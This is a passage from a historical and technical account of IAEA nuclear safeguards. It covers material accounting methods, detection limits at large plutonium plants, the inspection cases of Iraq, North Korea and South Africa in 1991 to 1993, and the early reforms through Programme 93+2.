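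The negotiators' intent is less clear. They ended their last session in the lounge with a "Safeguards' Song" whose chorus was "We Agree!", as the British delegate Peter Kelly recalled. But Imai wrote in the same year that on a number of occasions not everyone had understood the agreed text in the same way. He blamed the shortage of time and the nature of large negotiations. Imai did not say that "all" was one of these cases, but his remark makes it risky to claim the committee had a single view.

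The main legal case against the broad reading relies on what governments did later. Arms Control Law's *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014) criticises a source used by Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer who defends the broad reading, because it contains very little about the views of countries other than the United States in the INFCIRC/153 negotiations. The article prefers a study of the 1990s Additional Protocol negotiations, which covers many governments' views. According to that study, the Secretariat and the member states either wanted explicit new authority or were ready to proceed as if they needed it.

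The criticism of Rockwood's source is fair, but it does not prove the narrow reading. According to the study, governments barely debated the legal question in the 1990s because they wanted to avoid a long and possibly inconclusive argument. Their caution is weak evidence of what other delegates had meant in 1971. A government could also accept that the IAEA already had a duty to check that a state had declared everything, yet think the agency needed a new agreement before it could use particular methods, such as demanding information about factories that contained no nuclear material. The IAEA later held that existing agreements allowed some of the new measures, but that others needed additional legal authority.

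The Board has since sided with the broad reading. In 1992 it reaffirmed the agency's right to special inspections. In its November 2022 resolution on Iran, it cited the Director General's conclusion that he could not confirm the "correctness and completeness" of Iran's declarations under its NPT agreement (IAEA, 2022). Iran had not credibly explained traces of processed uranium at three places it had never declared.

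In the 1970s and 1980s, though, the legal right would have made little difference without a way of using it. The agency and its members gradually agreed that inspectors should look for undeclared activities inside declared plants, such as a reactor secretly making extra plutonium. According to Carlson and colleagues, the IAEA also recognised that a state might have a separate secret programme, but thought that inspectors had no way to detect one. They quote a statement from the period that described inspectors "roaming around in sovereign States" in search of hidden plants as "universally unacceptable". The IAEA expected any government that found such a plant by its own means, such as intelligence, to report it to the agency. Inspectors concentrated on checking the material that states had declared.

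## Counting nuclear material: a worked example

Inspectors check declared material much as auditors check a warehouse, by comparing the books with what is on the shelves. The inspectors' job is harder because plutonium and uranium are often in the form of powder, liquid or dust, which nobody can measure exactly. This example uses a hypothetical plant that mixes plutonium oxide with uranium oxide to make reactor fuel, in a country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

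### One year in a fuel plant

Before the first plutonium arrives, the government fills in a design information questionnaire, which covers the building's layout, the amount and form of the material inside, the route it takes and the operator's accounting methods. Inspectors visit to check that the building matches the answers. The IAEA then divides the plant into material balance areas, which are spaces such as a store or a processing hall where the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves and establish how much is inside. Small areas make it easier to tell where material went missing, but each one adds paperwork.

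The operator records every batch that crosses a boundary. The IAEA relies on these records partly because it has little money. In the mid-1990s it spent about $70 million a year on safeguards for some 900 installations, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995). Safeguards equipment for one large reprocessing plant in Japan was going to cost tens of millions of dollars.

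Once inspectors have compared the records with the state's reports, they test some of the material. They weigh containers, measure the radiation coming from them, and send small samples to a laboratory. Suppose the store holds 400 cans, each containing 1 kilogram of plutonium. To take 8 kilograms, a government would have to replace eight cans with dummies. If inspectors test 100 cans at random, and testing a dummy always exposes it, they have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the eight, which is the probability the IAEA aims for with plutonium.

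Inspectors then seal the cans they have tested, and cameras cover the places where cans move. The IAEA glossary lists ways around these measures, such as tampering with the cameras or borrowing material from another plant while the inspectors are there. To guard against borrowing, the agency co-ordinates some of its checks across a country.

The IAEA can also miss its inspection goals for ordinary reasons, such as broken cameras, late samples and staff shortages. In 1979 it fully met only 27 per cent of these goals, and 60 per cent for material that could go straight into a weapon. By 1984 the figures were 53 and 71 per cent. A missed goal usually meant that assurance came late, because the next stocktaking normally accounted for the material.

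Once a year the operator stops work, cleans out the equipment and measures all the nuclear material in the plant while inspectors check the results. At a large plant this takes about a week.

### Closing the balance

The stocktaking gives the last figure the inspectors need for a simple sum:

**Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

Here are two years at the invented plant, in kilograms of plutonium. Shipments include waste.

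| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 120.0 | 128.8 |
| Receipts | 300.0 | 300.0 |
| Shipments | 290.0 | 290.0 |
| Closing stock according to the books | 130.0 | 138.8 |
| Closing stock as measured | 128.8 | 129.8 |
| **Material unaccounted for** | **1.2** | **9.0** |

Whether 1.2 kilograms matters depends on how good the measurements are. Suppose the combined measurement errors have a standard deviation of 2 kilograms. If nothing is missing, the result will fall within 2 kilograms of zero in about two years out of three. The usual practice is to raise an alarm at 1.645 standard deviations, here 3.29 kilograms, because measurement error alone will exceed that in only 5 per cent of years. The first year's result is well below this threshold, so the balance closes. A plant that reported exactly zero every year would give inspectors more reason for suspicion, because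 measurement error should make the results vary.

Measurement error of that size would produce the second year's gap of 9 kilograms only a few times in a million, so something is wrong with the plant or its books. But the gap doesn't prove diversion, because powder may have stuck inside the machines, somebody may have underestimated the waste, or a scale may be out of adjustment.

In *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, Lyman (2005), of the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes a similar case at a real fuel plant at Tokai in Japan. The plant opened in 1988 and had 69 kilograms of plutonium unaccounted for by 1994. Much of it was powder stuck in the equipment, but the instrument for measuring that powder in place had an error of about 15 per cent, or some 10 kilograms, so the IAEA could not rule out the loss of a bomb's worth. It asked the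 operator to cut open the sealed boxes and take the powder out, and the operator refused. After an American campaign group made the dispute public in 1994, the operator gave way, spent $100 million on the clean-up, and by November 1996 had reduced the gap to less than 10 kilograms. Nobody showed that any plutonium had left the site, but accounting for most of the missing material took years, even in a co-operative country, when the goal was to detect a diversion within one month.

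A government might also take a little at a time. Removing 2 kilograms a year from the invented plant would set off the alarm only about one year in four, and would yield 8 kilograms after four years. Inspectors therefore have to check the running total as well as each year's figure.

### Where the 8 kilograms come from

The IAEA designs its inspections to detect, within a set time, the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount that could be enough to make one bomb. The table gives the main figures, from Carlson and colleagues.

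| Material | Significant quantity | Time allowed for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Either of these in spent fuel | As above | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The uranium figures refer only to uranium-235, so 75 kilograms corresponds to 1,875 kilograms of fuel enriched to 4 per cent. Two spent fuel assemblies from a common type of power reactor contain roughly 8 kilograms of plutonium.

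The IAEA has no weapon designers, so it took the amounts from advice that the nuclear-weapon states gave in the mid-1960s. An advisory group on safeguards later guided it on both the amounts and the times. The times come from estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts, assuming it had already built and tested everything else. The estimates are seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for plutonium oxide, and one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel.

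The amounts are probably too high. In 1994 the US Department of Energy declassified a statement that 4 kilograms of plutonium is hypothetically enough for one explosive device. In 1990 Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, had asked the nuclear-weapon states whether the definitions needed revising, and he got no answer. Defenders of the 8 kilograms point out that it allows for material lost in manufacture and was never meant as the minimum a skilled designer would need. The practical objection to lowering it is that inspectors would have more work. In the store of 400 cans, they would have to test 175 cans instead of 100 when looking for a loss of 4 kilograms. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this extra work was one reason the United States was reluctant to change the figure, and doubted that changing it would be the best use of any new money.

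A state could turn stolen plutonium oxide into bomb parts in three weeks or less, but inspectors have a month to notice the theft. The IAEA requires only that the two periods be of the same order of magnitude. Some critics say the alarm must come early enough for other governments to stop the state from building a bomb. Where states may stockpile separated plutonium, even instant detection would come too late, because governments would almost certainly need weeks or months to agree on a response. Insisting on that much warning therefore means arguing for something like the international ownership that the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants proposed in 1946.

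### Eight kilograms in seven tonnes

The method works fairly well at the invented fuel plant, where a loss of 6.6 kilograms or more would set off the alarm 95 per cent of the time. It breaks down at very large plants, because the measurement error grows with the amount of material while the loss it needs to detect stays at 8 kilograms.

A plant that reprocesses 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, about the capacity planned for Rokkasho in Japan, handles 7,200 kilograms of plutonium a year if the fuel is 0.9 per cent plutonium. With an error of 1 per cent, the standard deviation is 72 kilograms and the alarm goes off at 1.645 times that, or 118 kilograms. A loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger to set off the alarm 95 per cent of the time. The smallest loss that inspectors can detect with confidence is therefore 3.29 × 72, or about 237 kilograms, nearly 30 significant quantities.

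A loss of 8 kilograms, about one bomb's worth, would set off the alarm in about 6 per cent of years. The alarm would go off in 5 per cent of years even if nothing were missing, so the yearly balance is almost useless for detecting a loss of that size. To detect 8 kilograms with the same confidence, the operator would have to cut the error to about 2.4 kilograms, or 0.03 per cent of the plutonium.

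Marvin Miller, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this calculation well known in 1990. As Lyman recounts, he calculated a threshold of 246 kilograms for Rokkasho and concluded that the IAEA could not meet its detection goals at large plutonium plants. The Office of Technology Assessment assumed fuel with 0.8 per cent plutonium and calculated a threshold of 26 significant quantities, which would still be five if measurements were five times as accurate. It judged conventional accounting adequate only for plants handling not much more than 100 tonnes of fuel a year.

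The size of the problem depends on the 1 per cent measurement error. An analysis of Thorp, a British plant larger than Rokkasho, predicted an error of about 6.7 kilograms a year after a complete washout, which gives a threshold of almost three significant quantities. But those figures were design targets, and real plants have done worse. By January 2003 Japan's older reprocessing plant at Tokai had measured 206 kilograms less plutonium than reactor operators were thought to have sent it since 1977, a shortfall of nearly 3 per cent. Japan later attributed all but 59 kilograms to waste, discarded fuel casings and radioactive decay. Lyman doubts that anyone could know those amounts so precisely.

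The IAEA's rules once allowed for this. Its "accountancy verification goal" was 8 kilograms or 3.3 per cent of a plant's yearly plutonium, whichever was larger, so an 800-tonne plant could have met the goal with some 238 kilograms missing. The agency dropped the goal in its revised criteria of 1991, which Lyman thinks could be seen as a way of hiding an embarrassing number. The change at least ended the practice of basing the goal on what the instruments could do, though it did not improve the instruments.

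### Cameras, pipes and weekly balances

The IAEA doesn't rely on the yearly balance alone. To steal plutonium from a reprocessing plant, the operator has to get it out of the building, which is difficult at most points in the process. Just after the spent fuel dissolves in acid, each litre of solution contains only about 2 grams of plutonium and is dangerously radioactive. Taking 8 kilograms would mean removing some 4,000 litres through a hidden pipe and replacing them with something that gave the same instrument readings. Near the end of the process, 30 to 40 litres would be enough, so inspectors need to watch that stage most closely.

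They also check the pipes while the plant is under construction, since radiation later keeps people out. But more than 1,000 pipes, cables and other lines pass through the shielding of a large plant, and IAEA experts admit they can never completely rule out a hidden one.

The other remedy is near-real-time accounting, in which the operator strikes a balance weekly or even daily. If the 800-tonne plant runs for 50 weeks a year, 144 kilograms of plutonium pass through it each week. An error of 1 per cent is 1.4 kilograms, and inspectors could detect a sudden loss of about 4.7 kilograms.

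Emptying and cleaning a plant takes a week, so it can't be done every week. The operator has to measure the plutonium inside the tanks while the plant is running, and at Thorp that could be as much as 600 kilograms. If each of those measurements also has an error of 1 per cent, and the errors at the start and end of the week are independent, the threshold rises to about 28 kilograms. Published estimates for large plants are in the same range, from about 15 to 30 kilograms. That is far less than 237 kilograms but still two to four significant quantities.

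Slow theft is harder to catch, because 8 kilograms spread over 50 weeks is only 160 grams a week. Statisticians look for a running total that keeps drifting in one direction. They first need a period of honest operation for comparison, and an operator who planned to cheat could deliberately make that period look erratic.

The record at Thorp is not encouraging. In 2001 its operator and European inspectors said that the plant's near-real-time accounting was fully operational. In 2005 the operator disclosed that a broken pipe had leaked liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium inside the plant, unnoticed for eight months. Lyman calls the earlier claim a bluff. However, the first warning came from the accounting staff, not from the safety instruments, several of which were broken.

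So Miller was right about accounting on its own, and the IAEA's defenders are right that a thief would have to get past more than the accounts. Matthew Bunn writes in *International Safeguards*, lecture notes for an MIT course, that the effectiveness of the cameras and pipe checks is difficult to quantify, and the Office of Technology Assessment agreed. These measures also depend on the plant owner's cooperation. The team that designed the Rokkasho system called "open and full cooperation" the most important factor in its success, and a government intent on diverting material would not offer that.

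### A plant outside the books

The balance at the fuel plant would still close if the same government had a secret reactor elsewhere, because the secret reactor's uranium would never enter the fuel plant's books. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, traditional safeguards were designed to detect only one path to a bomb, diversion from a declared plant.

The Office of Technology Assessment judged that finding hidden plants was probably more important than making declared ones a little easier to check, but warned that diversion would become more attractive if checks on declared plants became too weak. The IAEA (2014) has kept accounting "at the core" of its work. However, according to Hiroshima for Peace, the agency in the early 2020s still concluded only that declared material was in peaceful use for 45 countries with comprehensive agreements but no Additional Protocol.

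## What inspectors missed: Iraq, North Korea and South Africa, 1991 to 1993

Twice a year, IAEA inspectors checked the reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, Iraq's nuclear research centre near Baghdad, and found nothing missing. In other buildings on the same site, which they had no routine right to enter, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium for a bomb. The agency learned this only in 1991, after Iraq had lost the Gulf War. Over the next two years it also had to judge the declarations of North Korea and South Africa, which had both run important nuclear plants for years without inspection.

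### What Iraq had declared

Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969, and its safeguards agreement took effect in February 1972. Iraq had declared two research reactors and a small fuel fabrication plant at Tuwaitha, according to Thome (1992), a member of the team that inspected Iraq after the war. Richard Hooper, a former IAEA safeguards official, also mentions a store for fresh fuel in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of recorded conversations from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Inspectors could enter only these four places, although the site had more than 80 other structures.

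In June 1981 Israel bombed a third and much larger reactor there, which France had built and Iraq had not yet started up. Israeli officials argued that Iraq would surround the core with natural uranium as soon as inspectors left, make plutonium in it, and remove the uranium before they came back. Hans Gruemm, then head of the IAEA's safeguards department, thought this scenario was seriously flawed. The equipment would have been easy to see, and the agency had planned to install cameras and visit every two weeks once all the fuel arrived. Fischer agrees in *History of the IAEA* that inspectors would have noticed, but he also thinks it is obvious with hindsight that Iraq wanted a bomb.

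Iraq's secret programme apparently began in the same year. After the raid, Iraq built an earth bank at least 30 metres high around Tuwaitha, with anti-aircraft guns on top. An extension of the bank ran inside the site and hid much of the site from inspectors at the reactors.

### Inspection by order of the Security Council

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a coalition led by the United States drove its army out by the end of February 1991. On 3 April the UN Security Council adopted resolution 687, which set the terms for Iraq after the war. The Council asked the IAEA to inspect Iraq's nuclear capabilities immediately, take custody of any material usable in weapons, destroy or remove the means of making more, and monitor the country afterwards. It gave a new UN Special Commission similar tasks for chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles.

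Inspectors could now go anywhere in Iraq without notice, copy or remove documents, and take samples and photographs. For this work, Hans Blix, the Director General, set up an Action Team that reported to him and was separate from the safeguards department. Ordinary inspectors had none of these freedoms, so the team's discoveries are a poor guide to what ordinary inspectors could have found.

Iraq's first declaration, on 18 April, mentioned neither enrichment nor plutonium. But earlier that year a scientist who defected from Iraq had claimed that the country was secretly using electromagnetic isotope separation. This process turns a uranium compound into a beam of electrically charged atoms and sends it through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 slightly more than that of uranium-238, and separate collectors catch the two streams. The claim seemed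 incredible because the United States had used the method during the Second World War and then dropped it as inefficient.

Governments also passed on intelligence. Before the first team left Vienna in May, it was briefed on a site called Tarmiya and advised to look for signs of gas centrifuge enrichment, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history funded by the US Energy Department. Tarmiya was an enrichment plant, but it used electromagnetic separation.

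In June, Iraqi officials refused to let inspectors into sites the team had named in advance, and the inspectors saw lorries carrying away parts of electromagnetic machines. In a conversation for PNNL, Demetrius Perricos, a senior member of the Action Team, recalls a shooting incident during the pursuit of one lorry. The team later recovered the parts. According to a 1997 IAEA report quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Iraq had stripped equipment from Tuwaitha and Tarmiya and hidden it elsewhere.

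Iraq issued a fuller declaration on 7 July. Eleven days later the Board found Iraq in breach of its safeguards agreement, the first such finding against any state. Only Iraq, which had a seat on the Board, voted against.

Iraq still denied that its Al Atheer plant was for developing and making nuclear weapons. In September, another team, led by David Kay, used intelligence to find a large store of documents. Iraqi officials took some of the documents back, and when the inspectors refused to give up the rest, the officials held the inspectors in a car park for four days. The documents showed conclusively that Iraq had worked on an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze fissile material until it can sustain a chain reaction. They also linked this work to missiles.

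### How close Iraq was to a bomb

Iraq had worked on electromagnetic, centrifuge and chemical enrichment, and had abandoned a fourth method, gaseous diffusion, in 1987. The programme employed many thousands of people. By French and other estimates, it would have cost an industrialised country more than $10 billion, but this is not an estimate of what Iraq spent. By September 1994 the Action Team had made 634 visits to 151 sites and supervised the destruction of more than 1,900 pieces of equipment and 600 tonnes of special alloys.

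Rolf Ekeus, who ran the UN Special Commission, estimated in 1991 that Iraq could have had enough fissile material for one device within as little as 12 to 18 months. In April 1992, weapon designers from the United States, Russia, Britain and France studied the captured documents and concluded, according to a press report, that Iraq had been at least three years from its first crude weapon. Ekeus's figure covers only the material, and depends on two unfinished enrichment plants working at full capacity without breakdowns. The designers' figure also allows for the difficulty of building the bomb, so it is the better guide to when Iraq could have had a weapon made from uranium it enriched itself.

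Neither estimate took account of a shortcut that Iraq planned after invading Kuwait. In this "crash programme", Iraq would have extracted the highly enriched uranium from its inspected reactor fuel just after one of the inspectors' twice-yearly visits. It would then have enriched the Soviet-supplied part further and combined it with the French part to make a single bomb. Iraq disclosed the plan only after General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected to Jordan in August 1995. It then handed over a large cache of documents that he had supposedly kept on a farm.

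Fischer calls the scenario implausible, but the IAEA had made it easier than necessary. Iraq had more than a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium, but the agency set the number of visits by how much each reactor held. Neither reactor held a significant quantity, so the agency's rules required only two visits a year. Fischer writes that if the agency had counted all the fuel in the country together, it would have made at least four visits a year and detected the theft within three months instead of six.

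### What routine visits could have shown

The table compares the main parts of Iraq's programme with the access inspectors had before the war.

| What Iraq did or planned | Could routine inspection have exposed it? |
|---|---|
| Take the uranium from declared reactor fuel | Yes, at the next visit, up to six months later |
| Separate a few grams of plutonium from uranium it had secretly irradiated | Perhaps in part. Iraq's only known working reactors were the two under inspection, but the inspectors could not enter the laboratory that did the separation |
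| Carry out enrichment and conversion experiments in other buildings at Tuwaitha | No, although inspectors visited the same site |
| Use small quantities of exempted uranium for research | No, because exempted material dropped out of routine checks |
| Produce more than 100 tons of ore concentrate at Al Qaim for a secret conversion plant | No, because the rules did not require reports or inspections at that early stage |
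| Build enrichment plants at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat | No, because Iraq had not declared either site |
| Manufacture centrifuge parts, magnets and bomb components | No, because factories without nuclear material fell outside the agreement |

Iraq did not yet have to tell the IAEA about some of its largest projects. The agency's standard arrangements required a state to send details of a new plant no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Ash Sharqat and the Al Furat centrifuge plant had not reached that point, so Iraq could have nearly finished them without breaking the reporting rule.

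The IAEA's defenders say that safeguards did what governments had allowed. After the war, the Action Team found the declared weapons-usable fuel untouched, so the inspectors had been right about the material they were counting. In the year before the war, several governments were tracking and intercepting Iraq's purchases for its centrifuge programme, but they gave the agency no evidence it could act on, perhaps partly because the purchases did not reveal where Iraq was using the equipment. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the agency could have followed up a tip about Tarmiya even if it had received one a year earlier.

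Critics can answer that the IAEA had powers it did not use. It had never used a special inspection to visit a place that a state had not declared. It had the right to study published information for signs of secret work, but did not do so systematically. It could also check whether a plant still matched its original design, but did not do so often. The 180-day deadline came from the agency's own standard wording, not from the text of the 1971 model agreement. Rosenthal and colleagues mostly blame the rules, but they also say the agency and its members took a "complacently narrow view" of their task.

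The complaint about the number of visits is the strongest, because the agency could have counted all of a country's fuel as one total without new rights or outside information. The complaint about special inspections is weaker, because an inspector who wanted one needed a place to look and a reason to give the Board, and Iraq had hidden both. According to Hooper, the Board had also always held that the Secretariat should not use information that only some states could provide. In July 1991 Blix told the Board that finding hidden plants would take intelligence about where to look, an unquestioned right to go there at short notice, and the backing of the Security Council.

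### How a swipe reveals hidden work

The Action Team gave the IAEA its first experience of environmental sampling, which only national intelligence services had used before. Work with uranium or plutonium sheds tiny particles that settle on nearby surfaces and are very hard to remove completely. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth and sends the cloth to a laboratory. There, a mass spectrometer sorts the atoms by weight and measures how much of each isotope is present, if necessary in a single particle.

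A particle with 20 per cent uranium-235 in a swipe sample means that somebody has enriched that uranium, even if the state says it has used only natural uranium. The particle alone does not show where the enrichment took place, since it may have arrived on second-hand equipment.

Chemists can also work out when plutonium was separated from spent fuel. Reprocessing removes almost all the americium, another heavy element. Plutonium-241 then decays into americium-241, half of it in about 14 years. A year after reprocessing, there are about 5 atoms of americium-241 for every 100 of plutonium-241 that remain. After two years there are about 10, and after three about 16. If samples from one laboratory show all three ratios, its staff separated plutonium on at least three occasions.

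The mix of isotopes in the plutonium also depends on how long the fuel stayed in the reactor, because more plutonium-239 turns into plutonium-240 over time. Plutonium and liquid waste from the same batch of fuel should therefore contain these isotopes in the same proportions.

Sampling can also cover a wider area than a single building. In 1992 the Action Team surveyed Iraq's main rivers, lakes and canals, and began testing the water twice a year for traces of undeclared nuclear plants. It had found none by the end of 1996.

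### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until 10 April 1992, nearly five years late. Until then the IAEA had officially known only of a small Soviet-supplied research reactor and a test assembly. In its first report, on 4 May, North Korea also declared a fuel plant, a reactor with 5 megawatts of electrical output, two much larger reactors under construction, and a "radiochemical laboratory" at Yongbyon. The laboratory was in fact a large reprocessing plant. One of the reactors under construction, a 50-megawatt unit due for completion in 1995, could have made 40 to 50 kilograms of plutonium a year.

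North Korean officials presented less than 100 grams of separated plutonium. They said they had reprocessed fuel only once, in 1990, using a few dozen damaged fuel elements, and had removed no other fuel from the 5-megawatt reactor.

North Korea voluntarily let inspectors sample the plutonium and waste and wipe the sealed boxes in which workers had handled plutonium. Laura Rockwood, then an IAEA lawyer, told PNNL of the sampling that North Korean officials "didn't know how powerful it was". If North Korea's account had been true, the samples from mid-1992 should all have pointed to a single operation about two years earlier, but the analysis showed several. Perricos says the isotopes in the plutonium also did not match those in the waste, and that Blix compared them to two gloves that did not fit.

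The samples proved the declaration wrong but could not show whether North Korea was hiding grams or kilograms of plutonium. American officials suspected that it had removed as much as the whole reactor core in 1989 and reprocessed the fuel. Waste from the reprocessing would help inspectors estimate how much fuel it had processed.

The United States gave the IAEA satellite images of two undeclared structures near the reprocessing plant. The structures looked like waste stores, and North Korea had disguised them with earth, grass and trees. Inspectors could compare them with a waste site of the same Soviet type that they had seen in Iraq. When the agency asked to visit, North Korea refused, saying that the buildings were military and had nothing to do with the plant.

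### The refusal of 1993

Blix formally requested a special inspection in February 1993, and North Korea rejected it. The Secretariat then presented its findings and the satellite images to the Board, which was essentially "stunned to silence", Rosenthal and colleagues report. On 25 February the Board endorsed the request under the clause on urgent access, which the IAEA had never used before. The only earlier special inspection had taken place in Romania, where a new government had asked the agency to look into its predecessor's activities.

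Hooper thinks the satellite images mattered more than the Board's endorsement. He told PNNL that the Secretariat already had authority to ask for the inspection, but that the Board had never before accepted outside intelligence as evidence. Relying on such intelligence is risky because a government can choose which images to share. But the agency's own samples had already contradicted North Korea's account, so the Board did not have to rely on American intelligence alone.

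On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council. The Council passed a resolution on 11 May by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, but the resolution only "invited" North Korea to comply. In June, after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect.

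North Korea never granted the special inspection. In May 1994 it unloaded the 5-megawatt reactor so quickly and in such disorder that inspectors could no longer reconstruct the history of the fuel, which might have shown whether North Korea had replaced the core before. Under a deal with Washington in October 1994, it froze its declared plants in return for two modern reactors and fuel oil. But the IAEA would have to wait at least five years to see the waste stores. Critics in the United States complained that the deal paid North Korea to stop breaking its promises. Fischer thought the deal worthwhile if it really ended a weapons programme.

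The North Korean case strengthens the criticism that the IAEA had neglected its powers before 1991. Under the same kind of agreement that Iraq had signed, the agency detected a false declaration and demanded entry to an undeclared site. But the inspectors had satellite images and laboratories that could analyse swipes, which they had lacked in Iraq. The suspect buildings also stood close to declared plants. A plant elsewhere in the country, like Tarmiya in Iraq, would have been much harder to find.

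### Checking South Africa's past

South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991 and signed a safeguards agreement that September. It had built its own enrichment plants, and many governments assumed it had also tried to make bombs. The IAEA's General Conference asked Blix to verify that South Africa's list of nuclear plants and material was complete. Around this time, Rockwood recalls, officials in Blix's office settled on the phrase "correctness and completeness".

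The IAEA team's main task was to work out how much highly enriched uranium South Africa had made since the 1970s. It did this partly by drawing up a balance of the uranium-235 at the pilot enrichment plant. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reports an "apparent discrepancy" in that balance. Part of the problem was that the plant's managers had kept careful accounts of enriched uranium but had no formal programme for measuring the depleted uranium left over, which they considered almost worthless.

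A small error in measuring an enrichment plant's depleted uranium can hide enough uranium-235 for a bomb. Suppose a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium and 98 tonnes come out as depleted uranium. If the operator's figure for the uranium-235 content of those 98 tonnes is wrong by only 0.02 percentage points, the material balance is off by almost 20 kilograms of uranium-235, most of a significant quantity.

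The team therefore also estimated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced, using records of electricity consumption, breakdowns, shutdowns and chemical losses. The rules required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but it still had about 15 years' worth. Hooper and his colleagues worked through them with hand calculators. Experts from several countries, including some from the US Federal Bureau of Investigation, dated samples of the documents and ink to check for forgeries, Perricos and Hooper told PNNL.

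In September 1992 the agency reported that it had found no evidence that South Africa's declaration was incomplete. By then the team had visited two places that belonged to the weapons programme. One was an abandoned building at the Pelindaba nuclear site, where scientists had once run a test assembly. The other was Vastrap, an air force range in the Kalahari Desert. The inspectors saw a metal workshop with a concrete floor at Vastrap, took samples, and reported no evidence that anyone had tested a nuclear device. The finding was correct, but the concrete covered a shaft that South Africa had dug for a nuclear test.

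On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and later dismantled them. It had begun a seventh. Workers had melted down the highly enriched uranium and returned it to the civil nuclear corporation before the safeguards agreement took effect. Rosenthal and colleagues think that the agency's questions about the two sites, and about gaps in the uranium accounts, contributed to the decision to admit the programme. Perricos says the IAEA would otherwise have had to raise the matter itself, because South Africa had far more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor needed. That may be true, but the agency's 1992 report contained no hint of it.

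The South African government invited the IAEA to check that its nuclear weapons programme was over. The IAEA team, joined by nuclear weapons experts, compared the weapons makers' records of highly enriched uranium with those of the civil corporation. It also matched the serial numbers on surviving bomb parts with each weapon's logbook. Perricos and a Norwegian colleague, who could follow the Afrikaans because he knew Dutch, spent about four days in a vault with the papers. In July 1993 inspectors watched workers fill the Vastrap test shafts with sand and reinforced concrete.

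South Africa had destroyed most of its classified weapons documents in the week before de Klerk's speech. This kept the designs from anyone who might copy them, but also removed evidence. The team later recommended destroying the remaining sensitive parts and drawings, and keeping the archive records for only three more months. According to Perricos, the inspectors helped burn the papers in the desert.

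The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concludes that all the highly enriched uranium supplied for weapons had been returned. It also finds it "reasonable to conclude" that the pilot plant could not have made significantly more than South Africa declared. But South Africa had kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium it moved into the weapons programme, and the team had yet to explain a discrepancy at a second enrichment plant, which made reactor fuel.

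The team had a standing invitation to go anywhere, at any time, and used it to visit places that South Africa had not listed. The team was also lucky that South Africa had kept its records longer than the five years the rules required. Without the older records, the inspectors could not have reconstructed the early years of the plant, when it produced the uranium for the first bomb.

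## Rewriting the rules: from the 1992 decisions to the Additional Protocol

South Africa let inspectors go wherever they asked, but no rule required it or any other state to do so. In 1991 Hans Blix told the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee that safeguards needed "sharper teeth", including better information on nuclear exports. Most governments on the Board agreed that the system needed repair. But any new power would let inspectors into their own factories as well as those of the next country to hide a weapons programme as Iraq had, and the governments took almost six years to decide how much access to allow.

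### What the Board could do at once

The Secretariat made its first proposals in October 1991, and the Board approved a revised version in February 1992. Part of that decision reaffirmed the IAEA's existing right to conduct special inspections, which made it harder for North Korea to argue a year later that Blix had invented that right.

The other part dealt with the 180-day rule, which had let Iraq nearly finish the enrichment plant at Ash Sharqat without reporting it. Under the new wording, a state sends the IAEA design information as soon as its authorities decide to build or modify a plant. In their history of the reforms, Rosenthal and colleagues rate this as the most important of the quick improvements. But the rule belonged to each state's detailed arrangements with the agency, so every state had to accept the change separately. Iran did so only in 2003.

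Rules on trade were harder to agree on. The Secretariat wanted governments, including those of the nuclear-weapon states, to report exports, imports and production of nuclear material, starting from ore processing, and to report sensitive equipment. In February 1993 the Board endorsed a scheme that covered much of this but was voluntary. It adopted the equipment list that the main nuclear exporters already used to control their sales. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1999), 52 states, including the major suppliers, were taking part by late 1999. The reports let the agency ask a buyer what it had done with a shipment, but a government that wanted to hide a sale could leave it out of its reports.

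### Programme 93+2

Blix had meanwhile asked his standing advisory group on safeguards for ways to find undeclared activities without spending more. The safeguards budget had hardly grown in real terms since the late 1980s, while Argentina, Brazil and several former Soviet republics were bringing large nuclear programmes under inspection.

In its April 1993 report, the group suggested that inspectors take environmental samples routinely, work more closely with each country's own accounting office, and plan inspections around possible secret plants as well as declared ones. According to Mayhew's *Proactive or Reactive*, a comparison of attempts to reform safeguards, several governments complained that the group had not shown where the savings would come from. The Board asked the Secretariat to turn the ideas into concrete proposals and set out their legal and financial consequences.

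The result was Programme 93+2, named for its start at the end of 1993 and its two-year mandate. Governments wanted results to present in 1995, when NPT members were due to decide whether to extend the treaty. The staff combined legal analysis with field trials, especially of environmental sampling, which the agency had so far used mainly in unusual cases such as Iraq and North Korea. Sampling had worked in Iraq, a defeated country where inspectors had the Security Council's authority, but it still had to work at ordinary plants whose owners worried about trade secrets.

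In June 1995 the Secretariat divided its proposals into two parts. Part 1 contained measures it thought existing agreements already allowed, and Part 2 contained measures for which it recommended new legal authority. The Board took note of the plan to carry out Part 1 and urged states to co-operate. The table compares the two parts in their eventual form.

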